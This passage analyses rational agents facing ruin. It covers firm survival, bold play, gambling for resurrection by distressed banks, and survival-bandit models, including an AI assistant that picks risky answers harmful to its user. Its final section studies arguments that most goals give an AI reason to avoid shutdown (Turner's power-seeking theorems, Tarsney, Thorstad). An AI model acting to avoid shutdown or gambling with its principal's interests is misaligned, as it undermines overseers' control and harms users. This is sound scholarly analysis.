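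Capital therefore never stays above this level. Each time capital reaches it, there is a fixed chance that losses will take it to zero before it returns. A firm can survive this many times, but it eventually fails, and Dutta and Radner show that its expected life is finite.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 10%. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a best reserve of about 57. A firm that starts with this much capital is worth 100 to its owner and lasts about 27 years on average. If the owner instead withdraws a steady amount *w* each year, the probability that the firm survives for ever is

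1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*),

where *m* is average yearly earnings, *y* is starting capital and *s* is the variance of earnings. With withdrawals of 8 a year, the firm has about a 44% chance of surviving for ever, but it is worth only about 64 to its owner. He would have to give up more than a third of the firm's value for that chance.

The profit-maximising entrepreneur is cautious when capital is close to zero. He picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as someone who cared only about survival would. He takes larger risks as capital grows, and at the withdrawal level he picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever its variance. An observer who saw him only in a crisis might conclude that he would do anything to keep the firm alive.

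A firm in trouble can often raise more money, but Dutta and Radner argue that a profit-maximising firm would then need endless rescues. If each rescue cost more than the last, the owner would eventually prefer to let the firm close.

The assumption of decreasing returns is a more serious limit. An investor who can keep reinvesting at a return above the interest rate has no reason to stop at a fixed reserve. Dutta and Radner exclude this case because the maximum profit would be infinite or zero, so their theorem does not cover a gambler whose whole fortune compounds without limit. But a single counterexample refutes a claim about every rational agent, and many real businesses cannot grow indefinitely at the same rate of return.

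### Agents that never spend their last dollar

In some models of saving, the best plan can avoid ruin. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) considers a consumer who has power utility, discounts the future and can freely choose how much to spend. It proves that this consumer need never run out of assets. Suppose the consumer planned to spend everything this year and had no income next year. Saving a tiny amount would sacrifice very little now, and the first cent spent next year would be extremely valuable, because the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The consumer can therefore always improve on a plan to spend its last dollar.

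For example, an agent with *g* = 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9, $100 in cash, and no income or interest does best by spending 19% of its remaining money each year. It has about $1.48 left after 20 years, and its money never reaches zero.

Now suppose the same agent, with the same patience and utility function, also gets free meals worth $10 a year, which it cannot save or sell. Its best plan is then to spend its last dollar in the seventh year. The plan changes because the meals make the marginal value of consumption finite, rather than infinite, when the agent has no money left.

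The owner of the dividend-paying firm is like the agent with free meals. A dividend of 1 is worth the same to him whether or not he received one last year, so he has no special reason to save something for a year in which he would otherwise get nothing.

An agent must also be able to cut its spending. If the agent without free meals must spend the same amount each year until its money runs out, its best choice is to spend about $8.33 a year and go broke after 12 years. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana use a similar argument to show that fixed obligations can lead even a rational, risk-averse consumer to ruin. Their proof applies to consumers whose initial assets are large compared with their income.

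Finally, an agent may go bankrupt even if it would never choose to spend its last dollar. Dutta (1991) points out in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* that models of saving usually include a safe asset and an always-positive income, so the consumer can always avoid bankruptcy. Without these, no policy guarantees survival. The firm with capital of 1 closes after one bad period, however much its owner wants to avoid bankruptcy.

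In the standard model, which leaves out bankruptcy, a consumer with almost no impatience spends roughly its average income each year if it can. Dutta shows that if the consumer can go bankrupt, its best level of spending falls to zero at every level of wealth as its impatience disappears. It saves everything to protect a future that it values almost as much as the present.

These results also depend on how bad bankruptcy is for the agent. *Optimal Consumption-Investment Decisions Allowing for Bankruptcy* (Sethi 2002) surveys models in which the modeller has to supply the utility of bankruptcy, because the mathematics of saving does not determine it. This utility, which is *R* in the break-even formula, may reflect welfare payments, the distress of failing, or the agent's ability to recover.

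An agent that refuses to spend its last dollar may still gamble with it. The agent with *g* = 0.5, for example, accepts some all-or-nothing bets. *Optimal Consumption and Investment Policies Allowing Consumption Constraints and Bankruptcy* shows that an agent averse to risk in its consumption may even seek risks to its wealth.

### Who survives in a competitive market

Perhaps rational agents can choose certain ruin, but those that do disappear, so we will rarely meet them. Economists have used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. In 1953, Milton Friedman concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised expected returns, since the market would tend to remove those that behaved differently.

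Dutta and Radner reach the opposite conclusion, that after a long time practically none of the surviving firms will have been maximising profits. They first have to explain why investors would fund firms that don't maximise profits. In their model, firms differ in how much they could return to investors. The market rate of return depends on the least productive firms that still get funding, so an entrepreneur with a better firm can pay investors that rate and keep a surplus. He can take it as income or leave it in the firm as protection against losses. If he leaves enough in, the firm has a positive chance of surviving for ever.

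New firms keep arriving, but profit-maximisers do not accumulate. If 100 of them enter each year and last 27 years on average, their number levels off at about 2,700. If one firm that will survive for ever also enters each year, such firms eventually outnumber the profit-maximisers, and their share approaches 100%. They take about 2,700 years to catch up in this example, so the theorem may have little relevance to any actual industry. They would catch up much sooner if more of the new firms were cautious.

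A cautious firm can also fail in other ways. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that a firm with a large pile of cash may attract a takeover, but they leave takeovers out of the model. They also find that Friedman's argument works if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never accept less than the maximum return and only profit-maximisers would get money.

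*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) supports Friedman with a model in which no firm tries to maximise anything. Firms enter one at a time, and each produces a fixed, randomly chosen amount. A firm leaves when its accumulated profits fall below zero. As the market fills up, prices fall until almost all the surviving firms are ones that happen to produce the most profitable amount and have the best technology and the most favourable demand.

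The two models disagree mostly because they define profit differently. Luo's firms keep everything they earn, so higher profits always make them safer, whereas Dutta and Radner's entrepreneurs profit by taking money out, which makes the firm less safe. Dutta and Radner note that selection would favour profit-maximisers if "profit" meant earnings. In both models, selection favours firms that earn money and keep it, so neither supports the idea that selection favours whoever best achieves their own goals.

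In a 1992 paper, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied selection among investors who never go bankrupt but whose wealth rises and falls. According to Dutta and Radner, the paper shows that the investment rule most likely to succeed need not be the one that maximises the investor's utility. For example, the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than an agent with *g* = 0.5. Luo reports that in a 2002 paper on firms, Blume and Easley found that the market does favour profit-maximisers, but that models that assume profit maximisation still describe the market's long-run behaviour poorly.

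Which agents do better also depends on whether we count survivors or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which agents that put survival first come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### An evolutionary simulation

In *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, Kendiukhov (2024) used a simulation to test whether evolution would produce agents that care about long-run growth. The agents face Peters's coin, which raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each of 1,000 agents has its own estimate of the chance of heads, starting at the true value of 0.5, and uses it to calculate the expected result of a toss. In each generation, the program makes small random changes to these estimates, tosses the coin 1,000 times, and works out the average growth rate per toss. It then selects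 the ten agents whose calculations came closest to that rate and gives the average of their estimates to all 1,000 agents in the next generation.

After many generations, the agents put the chance of heads at about 0.39. That estimate implies an expected loss of about 5% per toss, which matches the typical loss per toss over a long series. When Kendiukhov added a small chance of losing everything, the agents became roughly ten times as pessimistic.

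But these agents never bet and can't go broke. The program removes those that poorly predict the growth rate of a single long series of tosses. If it had instead scored them on predicting the average wealth of a vast number of players after one toss, those that kept the true estimate of 0.5 would have won. So the simulation shows which beliefs best predict typical growth, but doesn't test whether agents that maximise growth outlast or outcompete those that don't.

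### Surviving and being rational

Suppose 1,000 owners each start a firm with capital of 1, a 60% chance of gaining 1 each period and a 40% chance of losing 1. Half keep a reserve of 1 and pay out the rest as dividends, and half never pay a dividend. After 20 periods, the firms that paid dividends have almost certainly all closed, while about 167 of the others will survive forever. Someone who studied only the survivors would find that none had ever paid a dividend, and might recommend that policy. Yet the survivors' owners received nothing, while the owners of the firms that paid dividends received an average of 1.5 each.

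Survivors have, by definition, avoided ruin so far, but this doesn't show that their policy was rational, because that depends on what they wanted. If agents pass their preferences on to their successors, selection may gradually produce a population that wants to survive. That would be a good reason to expect ruin-averse agents in some environments, but it would not make the owners who took dividends irrational.

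Selection does not always favour agents that last, either. Suppose the owners use each dividend to found another firm of the same kind, whose luck is independent of the first. Each period, every firm then either becomes two firms, with probability 0.6, or closes, with probability 0.4, so the number of firms grows by an average of 20% a period. A family that starts with one firm has a 1/3 chance of lasting for ever, the same as a single firm that never pays a dividend. If there are enough customers for all the firms, the family's expected size after 50 periods is about 9,100. The policy can therefore spread through the market even though each firm that follows it is certain to fail.

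## When being close to ruin makes taking risks the best plan

The dividend-paying owner in the last section grows more careful as his capital runs out. A gambler who needs a fixed sum may have good reason to grow bolder instead. Suppose he has $25, needs $100, and has no use for any smaller amount. He can bet any part of what he has at even money, but he wins only 40% of the time.

### Bold play

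If the gambler stakes all $25 and wins, then stakes all $50 and wins again, he reaches his target. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he stakes $1 at a time, his chance is about 1 in 16 trillion. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are against a gambler like this, he can do no better than "bold play", which means staking everything he has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

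Every dollar the gambler stakes costs him 20 cents on average. He plays until he has $0 or $100, so his percentage chance of success equals his expected final wealth in dollars. With bold play, he stakes $25 for certain and another $50 with probability 0.4, or $45 on average. That costs him $9 on average, so his expected final wealth is $16 and his chance of success is 16%. With $1 bets, he stakes almost $125 on average and loses practically all his money. The best plan is the one with the smallest expected total stake, even though it means a 60% chance of ruin on the first bet.

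*Bold Play is Optimal When the Trials are Unfair* outlines the proof. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance of success from a fortune of *x* under bold play. A bet from the midpoint between two fortunes *r* and *s*, where *s* is larger, leads to *s* with probability *p* or to *r* with probability *q*. The proof shows that

*F*((*r* + *s*)/2) ≥ *pF*(*s*) + *qF*(*r*),

so the gambler never gains by making a different bet and then returning to bold play.

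*The Probability of Winning with Bold Play* explains that only the ratio of fortune to target matters under bold play, so someone with $25,000 who needs $100,000 has the same 16% chance as someone with $1 who needs $4. With $1 bets, the amounts matter greatly, and the person who has $1 and needs $4 succeeds about 12% of the time. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play is still best with discounting or limited time if the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than even money.

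Virtual Laboratories' *Red and Black* shows that in games with a minimum bet, the smallest bets are best when the odds favour the gambler. If he won 60% of the time, $1 bets would give him a 99.996% chance of turning $25 into $100, compared with 36% for bold play. He has the same goal and starts just as close to ruin as he does when the odds are against him.

He is willing to play the losing game because, if he misses the target, $25 is worth no more to him than $0. Suppose instead that he valued every dollar equally and got a bonus for reaching $100. If the bonus were worth $60, bold play would be worth 0.16 × $160 = $25.60, slightly more than the $25 he already has. If the bonus were worth $50, bold play would be worth only 0.16 × $150 = $24, so keeping his $25 would be better than playing boldly.

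### Gambling for resurrection

Limited liability can put shareholders in much the same position as the gambler, because they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a firm with assets of 90 and debts of 100 closes today, its creditors receive 90 and its shareholders receive nothing.

The owners could instead bet the firm on a fair coin toss that leaves it with assets of either 120 or 40. Expected assets fall to 80, but the owners gain 20 if they win and are no worse off if they don't, so they gain 10 on average. The creditors receive 100 or 40, an average of 70, which is 20 less than before. In the break-even formula, *V* and *R* are both zero for these owners, so they should accept any chance of ruin short of certainty. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection".

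Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, trace the theory to papers from 1976 that treat shares as an option. Shareholders can in effect buy the firm's assets by paying its debts, or walk away. This option becomes more valuable as the assets become more volatile. *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* shows that even a risk-averse firm invests more in a risky project under limited liability than under full liability, and invests as much as it can once its value falls below a certain positive level.

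The owners may refuse the gamble if they expect later profits from the firm. Suppose the creditors would wait, and staying in business is worth 30 to the owners in later profits. If they refuse the coin, they have 30. If they accept, they have an even chance of 20 + 30 or nothing, which averages 25. They should gamble only if staying in business is worth less than 20 to them.

Pegoraro (2024), in *Risk aversion with nothing to lose*, models a risk-neutral manager who chooses how much risk to take and loses her position if the firm's performance drops below a threshold. Under conditions that make the position worth keeping, she takes as little risk as possible near the threshold, even if gambling would benefit her in the short run. Similarly, in Varraso's (2025) model, banks with little net worth take less interest-rate risk to protect their future business, although deposit insurance still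 gives them an incentive to take more.

### What distressed banks and firms do

Banks look like the best candidates for gambling for resurrection, because insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money from a reckless bank. Ben-David and colleagues looked for it among US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They classed a bank as distressed in any quarter when it was in the bottom tenth for both its ratio of equity to assets and an index of its distance from default. This covered 4.1% of observations in the first period and 3.1% in the second. Distressed banks were 18 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail within three years, when the average failure rate was about 2%.

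On average, the distressed banks became safer over the next year. They raised their equity ratio by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis, and by less during one. They closed branches, cut dividends and issued shares. Their earnings became less volatile and their share of bad loans fell.

Surviving banks might have been the careful ones, so the researchers also looked at banks that later failed. Those banks had cut assets, staff and dividends too, but their losses were so large that their debts still rose relative to their assets.

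Some banks may have gambled even if distressed banks reduced risk on average, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that these banks might have reduced risk even more without the incentive to gamble. Supervisors also press weak banks to become safer, which could explain some of the reduction. But *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that banks reduced their debt by similar amounts in both periods despite large differences in regulation, which suggests that supervision was not the only cause.

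Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, behaved more as the theory predicts. Rising interest rates reduce the value of a bank's long-term bonds, and a bank can hedge against this with contracts that pay out when rates rise. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that riskier banks reduced their hedging as rates rose in 2022. Silicon Valley Bank hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later.

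If rates had then fallen, shareholders would have kept the profits, while creditors and the federal deposit insurer stood to bear much of the loss if rates kept rising. But Granja and colleagues only "speculate" that some banks were gambling for resurrection. According to a Hoover Institution summary of the research, selling hedges also let banks record accounting profits, so managers may simply have wanted to report better results.

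The evidence on other companies is mixed. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used a natural experiment in which firms' debt burdens changed for reasons outside their control. Firms made safer investments as they approached distress, especially if they had short-term debt, bank loans or strict loan conditions. A lender can punish an owner who gambles with a short-term loan by refusing to renew it.

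By contrast, *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* found that firms' operations became riskier after they issued debt, and that risk rose more at firms with low credit ratings. This is weaker evidence of gambling, because a firm may borrow to pay for a risky project it would have wanted anyway. Gilje's design deals with that problem better. Owners near ruin can have a strong incentive to gamble, but lenders, regulators and the value of staying in business often keep them from doing so.

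### Survival bandits

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how the incentives to gamble and to survive combine in one agent. It uses a model called a "survival bandit". In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. In the survival version, payoffs add to or subtract from a budget, and the game ends if the budget reaches zero.

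The agent knows the odds and maximises its expected total payoff over a fixed number of rounds, with no discounting. It can never lose more than its remaining budget *b*, so a payoff *R* counts as −*b* if it is a loss larger than *b*. The value of an action is then

expected capped payoff + expected value of the remaining rounds.

The cap encourages risk by making gambles with huge losses look better than they are. But the agent also has a reason to be cautious, because it gets nothing from the remaining rounds if its budget runs out.

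If the agent has a large enough budget to survive the worst loss in every remaining round, neither effect matters, and it takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

With a small budget and many rounds to go, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it in the game. Let *H* and *L* be the highest and lowest values that continuing can have, and let *d* be the most immediate payoff that the safest action could cost the agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent takes the safest action if this raises its chance of surviving the round by at least

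(*d* + *H* − *L*)/*H*.

Suppose *d* is 8. If continuing is worth between 60 and 70, an advantage of 26 percentage points is enough to guarantee caution. If the game is much longer and continuing is worth between 690 and 700, fewer than 3 points are enough. A second theorem gives a similar condition for surviving to the end of the game.

An agent with a small budget and few rounds left takes risks. In the last round, it has no later rounds to lose, and if its budget is almost zero, it has almost no budget to lose either. It therefore picks the action with the highest expected gain, counting losses as zero.

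Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. It can do one of three things:

| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | Expected change | Capped value in the last round with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

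The moderate answer is best on average, but the assistant gives the extreme one because a loss of 100 takes only 10 from it. In the last round, it gives the extreme answer at any satisfaction level below 50. If it plans for many more rounds, it asks for detail when satisfaction is low and builds up trust slowly. At higher levels, it eventually switches to the moderate answer.

In the gambling example, an agent starts with $1 and each round can either take a sure $1 or toss a fair coin to win $10. If it loses the toss, it loses $10, or everything it has if that is less. With three rounds to play, tossing the coin first gives an expected final wealth of $6.875, while taking the sure dollar first gives $6.50. With ten rounds, taking the sure dollar first is better, giving $11 compared with $10 for the coin. The agent has the same preferences in both games, so an observer couldn't tell from its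 first move alone whether it minds being ruined.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models, all now outdated, on the two games. Every model took the sure dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models tossed the coin when allowed to think at length, but took the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The two non-reasoning models also took the sure dollar.

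The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The models' workings are another reason for caution. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a full $10 loss even for a player with as little as $1, so it reached the right choice through an incorrect calculation.

### An agent whose losses stop before its principal's

An agent often acts for someone else, whom economists call the principal. If the principal has to pay whatever the agent's budget cannot cover, the two disagree about which risks to take. In the three-round game, the agent's best plan raises its own wealth by $5.875 on average. But if the agent goes broke with $1, the principal has to pay the other $9 of the loss. Once those payments are included, the same plan gains the principal only 25 cents on average, while taking the sure dollar three times would have gained $3.

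Increasing the penalty for the outcome the principal fears has no effect in this model, because an assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty for the extreme answer is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead. If the principal adds a bonus of more than 8 to the neutral outcome, which only asking for detail produces, the assistant in the last-round example will ask for detail. They prove that some bonus of this kind works whenever two actions have no possible outcomes in common.

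They are not quite right to suggest that, if asking for detail were impossible, the principal could not rule out the extreme answer at low budgets. A large enough bonus for the −20 outcome would make the assistant prefer the moderate answer, since the extreme answer never leads to that outcome. But few designers would want to reward an assistant for annoying its user.

Penalties are also futile only if the cap is part of what the agent maximises. If the designers can subtract the full 100 from the agent's score when the game ends, they remove its reason to gamble. This is harder if the agent is a company whose owners keep its profits than if it is a program whose score the designers control.

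The agent and principal can also disagree because they plan over different lengths of time. An agent that plans for only a few rounds may gamble with a budget that its principal wanted to last for years. Lengthening the agent's horizon makes it more cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. In the assistant example, the agent stops giving the extreme answer at some horizon between 100 and 200 rounds, which is long for one conversation.

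The model has a single resource, and the agent knows all the odds and plans perfectly. An agent that had to learn the odds might run out of budget before it discovered which actions were dangerous.

### Prospect theory and catastrophic states

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes how people depart from expected utility theory. They tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose, and losses affect them about twice as strongly as equal gains. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) derives similar patterns for an agent that values every unit of payoff equally.

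The agent has a stock of some resource, and if the stock falls to zero, a catastrophe ends the process for good. Each period, the agent chooses between a safe action that changes the stock by a fixed amount and a risky one that produces a win or a loss. Its payoff is the change in the stock, and it discounts future payoffs. Unlike the agent in the survival bandit, it bears every loss in full, and the catastrophe may carry an extra penalty.

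In what Chen calls a growth environment, both actions increase the stock on average, the risky one by more. In one example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe has a value of −100. The agent takes the safe action while a single loss could ruin it, even though this can mean some 30 periods of slow growth. Once it is far enough from ruin, it takes the risky action.

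In a decline environment, both actions reduce the stock on average, and the safe one reduces it less. In Chen's example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The catastrophe has a value of −100,000. If the stock is 16 or less, the safe action brings catastrophe immediately, so the agent takes the risky one. Ruin is eventually certain whatever the agent does, but discounting makes the catastrophe count 5% less for each period it is delayed.

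Chen solved 495 versions of the model on a computer. In all 69 decline versions, the agent gambled when it was closest to catastrophe. A program that learned by trial and error, without knowing the odds, arrived at nearly the same values as the exact calculation. The pattern also held when the results of each action were randomly disturbed.

The paper also measures "loss sensitivity", the fall in the value of the agent's future after a loss divided by the rise after a win. Far from catastrophe in a growth environment, this ratio settles at

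(*z*^(−*r*) − 1)/(1 − *z*),

where *r* is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, and *z* is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

*B*[*pz* + (1 − *p*)*z*^(−*r*)] = 1.

Here *B* is the discount factor and *p* is the chance of winning. In the growth example the ratio is about 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. With the same odds and discount factor but wins and losses of equal size, it is 2.14, so the boundary alone makes the ratio greater than 1. But the match with the human figure depends a good deal on the choice of example, because the ratio ranges from 1.55 when the agent wins 55% of the time to 4.34 when it wins 80% of the time.

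Chen also warns against treating the ratio as a measure of loss aversion, the psychological trait. When the agent is far from catastrophe, a win or a loss hardly changes the value of its future, so the ratio compares two numbers close to zero. The immediate payoffs are much larger, and the agent values them in proportion to their size, so it takes the action with the higher average payoff, as someone with no loss aversion would. Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour. The model covers only one resource, two actions and one boundary, and it leaves out other parts of prospect theory, such as the way people misjudge probabilities.

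How willing a declining agent is to gamble depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Chen's assumptions allow the catastrophe's value to be zero or any negative number. If it were zero in the example above, an agent with a stock of 16 or less could end the process by taking the safe action and losing 16. The gamble would lose 18 on average, and winning it would only prolong a process that loses money on average in every period. The agent would therefore take the safe action.

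## Whether most goals give an agent a reason to avoid termination

Whether Chen's agent gambled to keep operating depended on how bad Chen made the catastrophe. According to the majority claim, most possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid termination without such a penalty. An agent that has stopped operating can no longer work towards its goal, so *R*, the value of a world in which it has stopped, would usually be below *V*.

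### Survival as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any objective would resist shutdown. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes survival as perhaps the most obvious example and borrows Stuart Russell's illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

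Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis joins two claims, that survival would help an agent achieve many of the goals it might have and that agents will therefore pursue survival. The second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Whether most goals give an agent a reason to avoid termination depends only on the first claim, because the question is about the agent's reasons and not what it finally does. But the first claim would have to hold for most goals, and a "wide range" of goals could be well short of a majority.

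### Rearranging the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count the goals that give an agent a reason to avoid termination. Their agent faces a sequential decision problem with finitely many states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It maximises its average reward over an endless future. Rewards earned along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters.

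Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, which is absorbing, and the other leads to a hall from which the robot can enter any of *n* rooms and stay there for ever. We don't know what the robot values, so we draw a reward for each of the *n* + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and shutdown is best with probability

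1/(*n* + 1).

That is 1/3 with two rooms, 10% with nine and 0.1% with 999.

To avoid depending on a particular distribution, Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and the end states are shutdown, room A and room B. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of the six possible arrangements, and the robot heads for a room in the other four.

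The proof takes any arrangement in which shutdown is the best end state and swaps shutdown's reward with room A's, which makes room A the best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours room A, so arrangements that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. If there is also a room B, then for some lists of rewards, fewer arrangements favour shutdown than staying on. Because the argument works for every list of rewards, Turner and colleagues can talk about "most" reward functions even though there are infinitely many.

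They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If moving left would kill the player immediately, it leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible end states open. Under most reward functions, moving away from the ghost is therefore better, even though the vast majority of these functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

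By the same count, most arrangements also make the robot avoid any other given end state. With nine rooms and shutdown, for example, 90% of arrangements make it avoid ending up in room 4. But the robot can pass through room 4 and leave, whereas it has to avoid shutdown entirely to end up anywhere else.

In a parallel from computer chess, Beal and Smith had a program give positions random values and search ahead for the moves that led to the highest values. The further ahead it searched, the better it played. A position with many available moves is more likely to lead to at least one position with a high random value, and having many moves is also an advantage in chess.

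### Horizon, control and indifference

The robot has to care about the distant future for the number of rooms to matter much. Suppose the hall also carries a reward, which the robot receives for one period on its way to a room, and that we draw all the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of *d*, shutdown is better than the hall if its reward exceeds

(1 − *d*)*h* + *dm*,

where *h* is the hall's reward and *m* is the best room's. On average *h* is 0.5 and, with nine rooms, *m* is 0.9. The probability that shutdown is best is therefore 0.5 − 0.4*d*. It is 50% for a robot that cares only about the next period, 30% at a discount factor of 0.5 and 14% at 0.9, and it approaches 10% as the discount factor approaches 1.

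The robot must also be able to choose among the end states. Suppose that if it stays on, a fair coin toss sends it to room A or room B. If the rewards for shutdown, room A and room B are 1, 0 and 0 in some order, the robot prefers to stay on in two thirds of the arrangements. But if they are 1, 1 and 0, it prefers shutdown in two thirds of them, because shutdown then guarantees a reward of 1 and staying on gives only an even chance of it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the symmetry their theorem requires hard to find.

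The word "most" is also misleading because the theorem compares only the arrangements that favour staying on with those that favour shutdown, and leaves out those in which both are equally good. Suppose there are 99 rooms, and 60 of the 100 end states fully satisfy the robot's goal while the rest do not satisfy it at all. Shutdown satisfies the goal in 60% of arrangements, so in those the robot has no reason to avoid it. The theorem still holds, because the other 40% favour staying on and none favours shutdown. But the majority claim is that most goals give the agent a reason to avoid termination, and most arrangements of a goal this easy to satisfy do not.

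An agent that prefers to stay on does not always seek more power. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position as the best reward the agent can get from it, averaged over possible goals. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, a choice between two end states scores 2/3, and a choice among three scores 3/4. In one of their examples, an agent can take a longer path to three end states or a more direct path to two of them. The longer path gives it more power, but two thirds of the goals favour the direct one, because the extra end state is the best of the three only a third of the time.

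The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which Turner and colleagues concede is rarely true of trained systems. But Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to many decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the target changes what the procedure chooses. Suppose the robot picks its favourite end state only half the time and otherwise picks one at random. Averaged over all the arrangements, it still ends up in shutdown only once in *n* + 1 times. So an imperfect agent can show the same pattern, provided we have a reason to count every arrangement of its target equally.

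### Tarsney's argument from options

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion without discounting or rewards for states. An agent that stops operating can no longer influence the world, which leaves it with a single gamble over outcomes. If the agent could get the same gamble by surviving and doing nothing, then survival offers that gamble and possibly others. Having more options cannot make an expected-utility maximiser worse off. Tarsney then supposes that we draw the agent's utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome, no utility function ruled out in advance, and no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. If survival adds any new gamble, such an agent is more likely than not to choose survival.

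In some cases, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others has a reason to avoid termination. Suppose shutdown leaves three outcomes equally likely, and an agent that stays on can move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.5 from shutdown and 0.51 from staying on. Other agents with a preference gain in the same way, however easy their goals are to satisfy. The point about indifference therefore does not apply to agents that can always make success slightly more likely.

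The assumption that an agent can get whatever shutdown would give it by surviving and doing nothing is more doubtful. The operators of the city's water supply will install a better program only if the old one is shut down. If the old program stays on and does nothing, the city keeps worse water management. Tarsney admits that the argument involves "a modicum of idealization", and it works best where nobody responds to the shutdown.

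Even when survival is always better, it may be only slightly better. The break-even formula gives the largest risk the agent should accept to stay in operation. Suppose failure would bring the outcome the agent values at 0, and staying on would let it shift one percentage point of probability, raising its expected utility from 0.50 to 0.51. It should then accept a risk of up to 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. If staying on would instead let it bring about any outcome it likes, its expected utility from success would be 1, and it should accept a risk of up to 50%.

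Tarsney calls this second position "absolute power" and argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of getting close to it. Nearly every agent would find such a position attractive. Where many agents limit one another and seeking power has drawbacks, an agent's options usually involve trade-offs, so we would need to know its goals to predict its choice.

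He proves that no ranking of positions by power can settle every trade-off. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and give the other nine equal chances. In another, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 25%, to the first, where it is 1/9. This matters for termination because operators often offer an agent a choice between different restrictions, and neither option may give it more power for most goals.

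The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may be biased towards keeping their options open, but that this bias does not guarantee that an agent will do whatever makes its options most secure. Gallow also argues that taking power from humans could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that seeking power is one of them.

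### How finely to divide the possibilities

The robot had nine rooms and one shutdown state because we described them that way. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 91 states and the robot still had nine rooms, the best end state would be in Dreamland for 91% of goals. The reasoning that most goals give the robot a reason to stay on would then imply that most goals give it a reason to enter Dreamland permanently.

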